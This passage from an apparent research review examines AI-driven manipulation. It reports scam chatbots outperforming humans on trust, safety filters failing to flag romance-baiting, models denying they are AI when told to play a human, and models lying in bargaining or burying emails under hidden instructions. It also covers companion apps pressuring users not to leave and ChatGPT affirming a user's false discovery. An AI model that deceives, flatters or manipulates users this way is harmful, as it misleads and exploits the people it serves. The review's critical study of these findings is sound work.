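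The evidence on trust is stronger. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their trust in the AI at 3.78 on average and their trust in the human at 3.31. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time. The gap was clearest in emotional trust, while the difference in perceived reliability could have been due to chance. Participants also sent most of their messages to the AI. Several called it a good listener, and one described its company as "almost addictive". Participants in Ibrahim's study also felt well understood by an agreeable chatbot.

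The human partners may have been easy to beat. They were chatting as part of their regular jobs, whereas real scam workers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. According to Greenberg, the researchers describe the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but six hours of training is not enough to make someone an expert. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can build more trust than a briefly trained stranger, but it doesn't show that an AI can outdo a professional scammer.

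Only one participant worked out without being told that a partner was an AI. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because oddities that participants had excused earlier now looked like clues. It is also much easier to choose between two partners than to suspect an AI when nobody has mentioned one.

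Nobody in this study promised a profit. The app was free and took only a moment to install. Participants also knew they were in a university study, so some may have thought the request was part of it, although this would apply to both partners. The study is about the trust a later promise would rely on, and it can't show how many participants would have given the AI $500 to invest.

### Why safety filters missed the conversations

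AI companies offer filters meant to detect harmful text. Gressel's team tested three of them on 250 invented week-long scam conversations that covered the contact and trust-building stages. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, and human experts checked 40 percent of them for realism. None of the filters identified any of the conversations as a scam. OpenAI's tool flagged 47, Meta's flagged five and Google's flagged four, but always for the wrong reason. For example, OpenAI's tool classed a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

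Meta's filter did flag 98 percent of the invented tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands, and 76 percent of the scams about online sales. The romance-baiting conversations contained no threats or urgent demands because they ended before anyone asked for money. A filter that treated daily questions about lunch and sleep as signs of fraud would also flag many real couples. The filter's failure to catch the romance-baiting conversations is weak evidence about whether filters could catch the investment offer, but if a scam group has a human take over at that stage, an AI company may never see the offer.

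Asking the other person whether they are an AI doesn't help much either. The researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to play a human and questioned them 300 times in total, and none admitted to being an AI. Greenberg reports a newer test, from mid-2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted it. When simply asked, ChatGPT 5.5 admitted it less than half the time and Claude Opus 5 never did, but both admitted it when the questioner said that using AI to deceive people was unethical.

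Anthropic told Greenberg that it had added fraud detection since the original study, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 percent of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers complete scams, which include the request for money and are easier to recognise.

### What the losses show about AI

The FBI's annual report gives separate figures for the 2025 complaints that mention AI:

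| | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment fraud** | | |
| Number | 72,984 | 4,356 |
| Losses | $8,649 million | $632 million |
| Average loss | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| **Romance fraud** | | |
| Number | 23,159 | 626 |
| Losses | $929 million | $19 million |
| Average loss | $40,100 | $30,400 |

The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so it may count a romance-baiting case as either investment fraud or romance fraud. The average loss is about three times as high for investment fraud as for romance fraud, which is consistent with people handing over more money when they expect to get it back with a profit. But people who invest may also have more to lose, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of promising a profit.

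Complaints that mention AI account for 7 percent of the losses from investment fraud and 2 percent of those from romance fraud. The true shares are probably much higher, because most victims can't tell whether software translated or drafted the messages they received. Almost none of Gressel's participants realized they were talking to an AI, even after a week.

On the other hand, the FBI's label requires only that the complaint mention AI, so it could include someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" product after an ordinary phone call from a human. The FBI takes the gap between the $632 million and the total as a sign that many victims don't realise AI's role. That may well be true, but the gap alone can't show it, because it would be the same size if swindlers had used no AI in the other cases.

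Even a complete record of which scammers used AI wouldn't show how much money people lost because of it. Suppose a scam worker defrauds five people a month without ChatGPT and six with it, taking the same amount from each. The worker uses AI in all six frauds, but only one happens because of it, so AI causes a sixth of the losses. If the worker would have defrauded six people anyway, AI saves the scammers some effort but doesn't increase the victims' losses.

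The trend over time doesn't settle the question either. Losses from all types of internet crime reported to the FBI rose by 26 percent in 2025, to $20.9 billion. But they had already more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, before ChatGPT was widely available. Cryptocurrency, the growth of scam compounds and people's willingness to report fraud could also affect the totals. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, notes that much fraud goes unreported, so the totals are probably far too low.

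Police who seize a scam group's records could better estimate how AI affects its earnings. They could measure how each team's earnings per worker changed after it started using AI, and compare that with the change over the same period in teams in the same compound that hadn't yet started.

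## What AI models and consumer products do in practice

Unlike scam groups, most companies that sell chatbots do not set out to deceive people, so researchers have had to find out whether their products manipulate users anyway. They have tested models in invented situations, audited apps and analysed records of real conversations. The tests of models usually involve no people, and the records have no control condition, so much of this evidence shows what chatbots do but not how much this influences people.

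### The same model in different settings

If manipulativeness were a fixed trait, a company could test a chatbot once as a salesman and know roughly how it would behave as a financial adviser. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested this idea with six models and 13,590 scored scenarios. (They presented the work at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference.) The scenarios covered six settings:

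| Setting | The model's task | What counted as manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Split 100 tokens with another AI, in proportion to the value each claims to place on them | Overstating its own value by more than 10 percent |
| Debate | Argue for a false claim in front of three AI jurors | Moving the jurors towards the false claim |
| Village | Pay tokens into a common pool that benefits everyone | Keeping tokens back |
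| Sales | Answer a buyer's five questions about a product | Giving false or misleading answers |
| Committee | Rate four candidates while secretly connected to one | Overrating that candidate |
| Inbox | Sort a user's email under a hidden instruction to play down one topic | Burying messages the user should see |

In each setting, the researchers varied the wording of the model's instructions in five steps, from banning manipulation to permitting it. They also varied the model's reward and how much manipulation would help, for example by giving the seller a good or defective product.

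A model can gain a lot by lying in the bargaining game. Suppose it values the tokens at 1 and its partner values them at 20. The model gets about 5 of the 100 tokens if both are honest, but 80 if it claims to value them at 80. Zaman and colleagues found that models almost never lied when their instructions banned manipulation. When the instructions neither banned nor permitted it, Gemini 3.1 Pro lied in 47 percent of its bargains, GPT-5.5 in 41 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 38 percent, Grok 4 in 28 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 6 percent and Llama 3.3 in 1 percent. When the instructions permitted manipulation, every model lied at least 30 percent of the time.

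How much a model manipulated in one setting did not predict how much it manipulated in another. The researchers ranked the models by manipulation in each of the first five settings and compared the rankings. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the models were in the same order and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated. The model that manipulated most in the debates ranked last when the models acted as sellers.

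Six models are too few to show much about how any two settings are related. The correlation between debate and sales was −0.54, but random rankings of six models would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 30 percent of the time. The settings also measure different things. The researchers told every model in the debates to argue for the false claim, so the debate score reflects skill at persuasion, while the sales score reflects willingness to mislead. A weak tendency to manipulate in all settings could still exist, but a company shouldn't assume that a chatbot that bargains honestly will also sell honestly.

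The main cause of manipulation also varied by setting. The instructions or the reward mattered most in the bargaining, village and inbox settings, where a model could misrepresent or misuse its own actions. In the debate, sales and committee settings, where a model could distort facts or judgements, it mattered more how useful manipulation was. For example, sellers misled buyers more about defective products. The researchers found this pattern in five settings and then correctly predicted the inbox result. With only six settings, though, the overall difference between the two groups could still be due to chance.

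They also concluded that telling a model about an incentive does almost nothing unless the incentive changes the model's actual payoff. That seems too strong, because in the inbox setting Gemini and Grok responded about as strongly to a sentence about their performance measure as to permission to manipulate.

No human took part in any of this. The buyer followed a script, and the jurors and bargaining partners were AI models.

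### Counting tactics and measuring beliefs

Other tests look for manipulative tactics in what a model writes. DarkBench (2025) checks chatbots' replies for dark patterns, which are design tricks that serve a company at its users' expense, such as favouring the company's own products. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations, testing 13 models in 1,000 four-turn situations in which someone asked for help with a problem such as a purchase, a life decision or emotional distress. Hidden instructions gave the model an objective, and a judge scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10, including flattering feedback, false urgency and encouraging dependency.

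Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other nine models. Most of the highly capable models scored high, but GPT-5.4 did not, so high capability doesn't necessarily lead to manipulation. Flattering feedback was among the three most common tactics, while false urgency was rare. None of the 15 categories is specifically about promised gains or rivalry.

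Yue and colleagues also report that simulated users resisted less when the models manipulated more, with a correlation of −0.89. GPT-4o played the user in every conversation, and people may react quite differently. Another copy of GPT-4o was the judge. The correlation is based on 65 averages, one for each combination of model and type of situation, which hides the variation between individual conversations.

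Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether detected tactics correspond to effects on real people. They recruited 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain, who each chose an everyday question and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The chatbot had a hidden harmful objective for some participants, a hidden helpful objective for others, and no hidden objective for the rest. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For instance, someone who asked whether to start investing rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

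The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the conversations and compared the results with how far each person's rating had moved. The methods that looked for manipulative tactics had correlations close to zero. The best predictor, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation.

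Some of this failure comes from the ratings themselves. People's beliefs moved by 3.3 points on average, but individual changes varied widely, and a typical person barely moved. Anyone who rates the same statement twice may give slightly different answers for no particular reason, and no detector could predict that. When the researchers asked language models to predict the change directly, the correlations were much higher, at 0.38 to 0.46. However, these models also received the person's first rating, which helps a lot because someone who starts at 95 has almost no room to rise. GPT-4o underestimated the average shift at 2.0 points, and Llama 3.1 overestimated it at 6.1.

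Even so, the result, like Google DeepMind's cue counts, points to a serious problem with tests that only count tactics. Suppose one chatbot uses a recognisable tactic in 30 of 100 conversations and moves people by 2 points, while another uses one in 5 of 100 and moves them by 6. A test that counts tactics would rate the second chatbot as safer. A developer who trained a model to use fewer recognisable tactics could end up with a chatbot that influences people just as much, in language that detectors miss.

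One harmful objective in Shen's experiment was to make overwork seem normal and increase competitive pressure. This is close to the missing test of rivalry, but the comparison with the detectors groups those conversations with ones that had four other kinds of objective.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner, and many earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They held 200 short conversations on each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user, and ended each one with a message such as "I think I'll log off now".

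On five of the apps, companions used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving in 37.4 percent of their replies to a goodbye. The share was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used such pressure. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. In about 16 percent of the manipulative replies, the companion hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie it had just taken. That is about six in every hundred goodbyes on the five apps.

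In records from three chatbots, including Flourish, users said goodbye in 12 to 23 percent of conversations, and more often in long ones. The audit doesn't show whether the companies planned the replies that urge users to stay. De Freitas and colleagues think Flourish's replies differ from the other apps' because the apps have different purposes. That is plausible, but a model playing a devoted lover may beg the user to stay even if nobody asked it to.

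To test whether the hooks work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly varied only Jessie's reply to the goodbye. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes, and they didn't know they would earn anything for the extra time.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
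|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The last reply promises a small benefit, something worth hearing, if the user stays. Because everything before it was the same for all groups, this is some of the best direct evidence that a chatbot's promise can change what people do. De Freitas and colleagues call this tactic fear of missing out. It has little to do with status, since Jessie didn't compare the user with anybody.

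The effect is partly due to politeness. An ordinary goodbye closes a conversation, while an announcement of one more thing leaves it open, and most people would think it rude not to answer. But the demand for an answer also left the conversation open, and people stayed much longer after the promise than after the demand. When the researchers read 50 of the conversations that continued after the promise, every participant had shown curiosity and only about 4 percent had reacted negatively. People who reported more curiosity stayed longer, whereas enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. Participants gave up about 80 seconds for the promise, so the experiment can't show whether a similar hook would get them to pay for something.

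In a later experiment, such tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to avoid the cruder tactics. It has less reason to stop hinting at something more, because people seldom recognise such hints as manipulation, as De Freitas explained to Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*.

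A longer relationship gives an AI companion more ways to pressure a user. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026) describes interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Companions kept asking for reassurance that the user loved them, ended their messages with new questions and sent notifications when the user was away. One woman had doubts about deleting the app after her companion said goodbye. Another woman's companion threatened to kill itself when she wanted to break up, which frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a person.

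Some of these companions made promises that no software can guarantee. One told its user it would stay by her side whatever happened, and would find her if it ever entered the real world. But a company can change or shut down such a product at any time. De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users described something like grief.

One AI companion also competed with its user's boyfriend. While she was visiting him, it asked why she was with him and told her, "I could be better." This is rivalry, but over the companion's standing with her rather than her own standing with other people.

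The researchers found participants partly by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships, so the study doesn't show how common these experiences are. It also doesn't establish who is responsible. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide and based it on a character in a novel who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come more from the character than from a company's wish to keep its customers.

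### Rates in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closest to measuring how often something goes wrong in everyday use. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things about reality, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment, which is broader than manipulation because it includes cases where users simply ask the chatbot to decide everything for them.

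A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to people's moral judgements and to their actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

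The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of the first kind and 18,000 of the second each day if its users and replies resembled Claude's.

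Rates this low are hard to measure accurately. In 100,000 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5, which did the rating, would flag 76 as a severe risk to the user's beliefs. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 50 of those 76 would be false alarms. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' on a four-level scale more than 95 percent of the time, but that doesn't rule out an error of this size. The figures for actual harm, on the other hand, may be too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot, and people who still hold a false belief won't express regret about it.

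In conversations with a moderate or severe risk to the user's beliefs, Claude most often enthusiastically confirmed what the user already suspected or hoped, and the user then took the idea further. Claude seldom invented facts. In one group of conversations, users believed they were prophets, divine beings or otherwise chosen, and Claude told them they were right. The researchers give no separate rate for this extreme flattery, or for promises of any kind.

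Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to conversations in general. This fits the laboratory finding that people rate sycophantic replies highly. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe risks became more common in conversations with user feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude may have changed, or different people may have chosen to leave feedback.

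### Paid recommendations

A company that sells influence over its chatbot's recommendations gives the chatbot an objective that its users don't share. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how this could affect shoppers. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, while the rest talked to one of five leading models.

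| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Putting these books first in a chat worked about as well as putting them first on a search page. When the chatbot was told to be persuasive, people picked sponsored books more than twice as often. Only 22 percent of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias.

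The models praised sponsored books glowingly nearly every time. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them in a dull sentence or two, and the more they did this, the more often people chose the sponsored book. They often mentioned a sponsored book's popularity with other readers, but this had no clear link to whether people chose it. The models decided when to use each method, so these patterns don't prove what caused the sales. Still, they suggest that a chatbot can steer shoppers mainly by making the alternatives sound worse, without promising them much.

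In the experiment, the chatbot strongly steered participants' choices but did them very little harm. Each catalogue search returned the five books that best matched the request, and the researchers picked one of them at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored book was about as suitable as the others. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as anyone else. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who wanted to keep the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. An advertiser with a worse or more expensive product could do more harm, as with the commission-driven fund adviser.

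AI assistants now carry a lot of advertising, but these products may not do what researchers have measured in the laboratory. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer, and OpenAI chooses them based on the topic, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. The company promised to keep answers independent of advertising. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said letting companies pay for a higher place in the recommendations would be "catastrophic". By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

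If OpenAI keeps that promise, its advertisements will resemble the sponsored books that the chatbot merely showed first, which had little effect. Timing offers a greater opportunity for manipulation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that the system uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several turns of conversation, then auctions the ad space. Google and Microsoft also use the content of conversations to choose advertisements, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). Such a system could learn that a person has just lost a job and show them an advertisement for a loan when they are least able to judge it. OpenAI does not show advertisements in conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to users it identifies as under 18, but its excluded topics do not include money worries.

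OpenAI has gone further by testing Sponsored Agents, which *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced in September 2026. When users click on an advertisement, they can talk to a chatbot that the advertiser sponsors. This is much closer to the persuasive chatbots in Salvi's experiment, except that users have chosen to talk to a seller. The small difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions in the experiment suggests that knowing they are talking to a seller may not protect users much. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether people who talk to these agents buy things they later regret.

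### Agents that act for their users

An AI agent with access to someone's accounts can act against their interests without persuading them of anything. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, and it chooses a £45 model over an equally good £35 one because the first earns the agent's operator a commission. The user pays £10 more than necessary, though the agent made no promises and gave no compliments. By the usual definition this isn't manipulation, because the agent never tried to change what the user believed or did. The agent may still need the user's trust beforehand, and a company could use promises or flattery to win it.

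*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a conflict of interest. Website owners want agents to pass their advertisements on to users, users want clean answers, and the companies that run the agents have their own ways of making money. One solution it discusses is giving those companies a share of the advertising revenue. That would pay website owners, but it would also reward the companies for showing users more advertisements.

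Personal agents could steer their users' purchases, but so far there are no published measurements from agents that buy things for real customers. The nearest evidence is Zaman's inbox test, in which a hidden instruction told the agent that messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints or a competitor's product, counted against its performance. Llama 3.3 buried important messages on that topic 72 percentage points more often than other important messages when the instructions also permitted it to act on this, and 20 points more often when they forbade it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused almost every time. Whether a personal agent serves its user or its operator may therefore depend heavily on which model it runs on.

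### Promises of greatness

Some users of ordinary chatbots have reportedly become convinced that they had made a great discovery. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described one of the best-documented cases in The New York Times in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics powerful enough to break the encryption that protects the internet, and he contacted security agencies to warn them. When he mentioned that he hadn't finished high school, the chatbot compared him to Leonardo da Vinci and others who had changed the world without a degree. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time.

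Brooks stopped believing after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him the chance that it was real was close to zero.

The chatbot promised Brooks status as one of the great thinkers, and he gave up weeks to pursue it. The reporters could follow the order of events because he kept the transcript. He began with a question about the number pi and had no history of mental illness, so the chatbot wasn't just repeating a delusion he had brought to it. This one case is enough to refute the claim that such things happen only to people who are already ill.

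Brooks's case can't show what would have happened without the praise. ChatGPT also produced pages of convincing mathematics at any hour, and that alone might have persuaded him. In something close to an experiment, the reporters gave parts of the conversation to versions of Claude and Gemini to continue, and both encouraged the delusion much as ChatGPT had. Yet Gemini had dismissed the idea when Brooks brought it up in a fresh chat. A long conversation full of agreement therefore seems to make a model more likely to keep agreeing, but the test doesn't show which of ChatGPT's messages convinced Brooks.

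One case also can't show how often this happens. Journalists hear about the extreme cases, usually from people who have recovered and are willing to share their chats. Brooks may not be typical even of people who have had such an experience. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, most users who had acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed showed no regret and kept believing it, so they would have no reason to contact a reporter. Sharma's system could in principle count these users, but it examined one conversation at a time and could miss a delusion that grows over weeks, across dozens of chats that each seem fairly harmless.

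## How susceptibility differs between populations

Cases like Allan Brooks's show that chatbots can mislead people who are mentally well. Some groups could still be much more susceptible than others, meaning the same influence would change their beliefs or choices more. Researchers have compared people by country, personality and experience, but most of these comparisons measure how groups behave rather than how much the AI changes their behaviour.

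### Behaving differently without being more susceptible

Suppose researchers ask people in three countries to donate part of a bonus to a charity. In each country, a third of the participants first read some cards about the charity, and the rest talk to a chatbot that wants them to give. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Donated after reading cards | Donated after talking to the chatbot | Donated overall | Added by the chatbot |
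|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10% | 15% | 13.3% | 5 points |
| Country B | 30% | 35% | 33.3% | 5 points |
| Country C | 20% | 40% | 33.3% | 20 points |

People in country B donate far more often than people in country A, but the chatbot adds five donors per hundred in both. Countries B and C have the same overall donation rate, but the chatbot adds four times as many donors in C. People in A and B are therefore equally easy to influence, and people in C are easier to influence, but the overall donation rates alone don't show this.

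Whether A and B are equally susceptible depends on the measure. The donation rate rises by 5 percentage points in both, but this increases the number of donors by half in A (from 10 to 15 percent) and by only a sixth in B (from 30 to 35 percent). The odds ratios are about 1.6 in A and 1.3 in B, so people in A would seem more susceptible in a paper that reported only odds ratios. Percentage points are the better measure for a charity estimating how many extra donations to expect.

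To compare susceptibility between populations, researchers need people in each group who were exposed to the influence and people who were not, and they have to compare the effects directly. A clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't establish a difference, because the second group may just have been smaller.

### Britain, the United States and India

Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments on three topics (investments, supplements and public policy) with 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. They compared the countries on four outcomes for each topic. The table shows the number of topics on which each pair of countries clearly differed.

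| | India and Britain | India and the US | Britain and the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their opinion or choice | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Switched sides | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agreed to a step such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Committed money | 3 | 3 | 3 |

India therefore differed from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed from each other in five of 12. (The paper's text says that nine of 14 British-American comparisons showed no clear difference, but its own table lists 12, of which seven showed none.)

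On supplements and public policy, Indian participants were more likely than the others to agree to a further step and to commit money, but less likely to strengthen their opinion. On public policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their opinion and to donate.

The published figures don't give the chatbot's effect separately for India, the UK or the US, so they don't show that AI gets Indians to act more readily than Britons or Americans. When the researchers compared countries, they counted all the participants in each one, including the third or so who read cards and never talked to the chatbot. These comparisons correspond to the "Donated overall" column in the invented table. The researchers measured the chatbot's effect only for the three countries combined.

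The countries could easily differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, so they could sign it even if the chatbot hadn't persuaded them. If Indians in the sample are more willing to sign petitions, their signing rate would be higher even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

The tasks also differed. Each country had its own three policies, and one of India's would replace farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. The steady Indian fund might gain 12 percent in a good year, compared with 8 percent for the British and American one, and the risky Indian fund also had a somewhat wider range. The policy bonus, from which people could donate, was £3 in Britain, $3 in the United States and ₹180 in India. People may feel differently about giving up these sums, and those who do paid online tasks may come from different parts of society in each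 country.

Opinion ratings have a similar problem, because a participant who gave an extreme answer at the start had little or no room to move. If people in one country use the ends of a scale more often, they may appear to change their minds less.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one place may not apply elsewhere, and that companies should test for manipulation wherever they plan to release a system. The country comparisons alone don't show that people in India, Britain and the United States differ in how susceptible they are to AI. But the experiments don't show that the effects are equal either, so testing in each place is a sensible precaution.

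The researchers say they aim to release their data, which would let anyone calculate the chatbot's effect in each country. Comparing countries would be most informative for the choice of investment, where the chatbot with manipulative instructions raised by 32 points the share of people who strengthened their choice across the three countries. The comparison would be less informative for staking the bonus, where the average effect was about 10 points. With roughly 300 Indians and 400 Britons in each condition, chance alone could make the effect look 10 points larger in one country than in the other.

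The election experiments by Lin and colleagues are better evidence that effects differ between countries, because they measured the chatbots' influence in each country separately. The chatbots influenced Americans much less than Canadians or Poles. But each experiment covered a different election, at a different stage of the campaign. To tell whether the populations or the elections caused the difference, researchers would have to use the same unfamiliar topic in every country.

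Susceptibility may also differ by political leaning. In the American results, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters more than the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters. This doesn't show that Trump voters are more susceptible, because the two groups heard different arguments for different candidates, and one case may have been easier to make. A fair comparison would have both groups hear the same argument on a subject that neither party has taken a position on.

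### Self-esteem, work and personality

People commonly assume that, within a country, manipulation works best on the insecure, the poor or the uneducated. Sabour and colleagues collected relevant data before their experiment by asking participants about their age, sex, education, work and marital status, and by giving them questionnaires on personality, self-esteem, social support, attitudes to AI and traits thought to make people vulnerable to swindlers.

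The researchers scored each decision as −1 if the person moved towards a harmful option, +1 if they moved towards the best one and 0 if they did neither. They estimated how these scores varied with 27 characteristics of the person or session, separately for financial and emotional choices. The table shows the personal traits that had the strongest results in an earlier version of the paper.

| Trait | Type of choice | Associated with | P-value |
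|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger sense of obligation to others | Emotional | Better decisions | 0.008 |
| Lower self-esteem | Financial | Worse decisions | 0.03 |
| Neither full-time nor part-time work | Financial | Worse decisions | 0.08 |
| Stronger emotional attachment to others | Emotional | Worse decisions | 0.08 |
| More trust in AI | Financial | Worse decisions | 0.09 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no link. Researchers usually take a result seriously if its p-value is below 0.05. Only two of these results meet that standard, although the paper also offers explanations for the other three. For example, it suggests that the financial strain of unemployment leads people to take more risks.

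Two p-values below 0.05 are also about what chance would produce. There were 54 estimates, 27 for each kind of choice, so two or three would be expected to fall below 0.05 even if none of the characteristics mattered. Even the strongest result is not very surprising among so many estimates. If the estimates were also independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.008 or lower about a third of the time.

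That result is also unexpected, because the questionnaire item on sense of obligation was designed to help find people who are vulnerable to swindlers, who often exploit the wish to return a favour. In this study, people with a stronger sense of obligation made better decisions about matters such as a conflict with a friend. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people who care about social norms are better at recognising a constructive way to handle such a conflict. This may be right, but the researchers would probably have found an explanation for the opposite result too.

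The result for employment status is weak evidence about how unemployment affects susceptibility. Of the 116 participants who made financial choices, only 14 worked neither full-time nor part-time. Nine of them talked to a manipulative chatbot and five to the neutral one. The paper calls this group unemployed, but its table labels the category "Other", which could include students and retired people.

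Self-esteem is the most plausible of the five. If the estimate is accurate, people 10 points apart on the self-esteem questionnaire, which usually has a 30-point range, differed by about 0.2 in their decision score. The hidden objective alone lowered the score by 0.59, so the gap between a confident and an insecure person would be about a third of the gap between a neutral and a manipulative chatbot. That is big enough to matter, and someone should repeat the study to check it.

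But even a solid link between self-esteem and bad decisions would not show that manipulation works better on insecure people. About a third of the participants talked to the neutral chatbot, and the analysis assumed that each trait had the same effect with every chatbot. Insecure people may have made worse choices with all three. The comparison between countries has the same problem. To find out whether insecure people are easier to manipulate, the researchers would have to estimate the effect of the hidden objective separately for people with high and low self-esteem, and compare the two.

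The chatbots also had access to each participant's personality results, and the manipulative ones were instructed to consider the weaknesses that might go with those traits before replying. A link between personality and bad decisions could therefore have come from the chatbot treating people differently, as well as from people reacting differently to the same treatment. But none of the five personality traits was clearly linked to either kind of decision. This is a little reassuring about chatbots that know a user's personality, although the personality questionnaire had only ten questions.

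### Education and knowledge

Sabour and colleagues found no clear link between education and decisions. In the financial choices, the nine people who had finished only high school did slightly better than those with postgraduate degrees, but with so few people this could easily be chance. The estimate for sex was more precise. Men and women had almost the same scores in the financial choices, and any difference between them is unlikely to be more than about a third of the effect of the hidden objective.

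General education may matter less than knowledge of the subject. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants in their investment task about their attitudes to financial risk and gave them three standard financial literacy questions, on interest, inflation and whether a single company's shares are safer than a fund. In all three subjects they studied, they also asked how well participants understood AI and what they thought of it. The paper does not break down its results by these answers.

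That is a pity, because the samples are more than ten times as large as Sabour's and the researchers assigned people to the chatbot or the cards at random. Anyone with the data could check whether the chatbot moved people who got all three questions right less than people who got none. The answers about AI would be harder to use because participants gave them after the conversation, and a pleasant or annoying chat could have changed what they thought of AI. A person who had just chosen a fund with the chatbot's help might express more trust in AI as a result, and the trust would then look like the cause of the persuasion.

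### Age and loneliness

Warnings about AI fraud mention older people more often than any other group. Fred Heiding, who also worked on the earlier tests of models in different settings, worked with the news agency Reuters to test phishing emails written by chatbots. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or giving up information. About 11 percent of 108 older volunteers clicked.

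This shows that such emails work on some older people, but not that they work better on older people than on younger ones, because no younger people received them. The volunteers also didn't receive emails written by human scammers, so the test can't show what the AI added beyond saving the work of writing.

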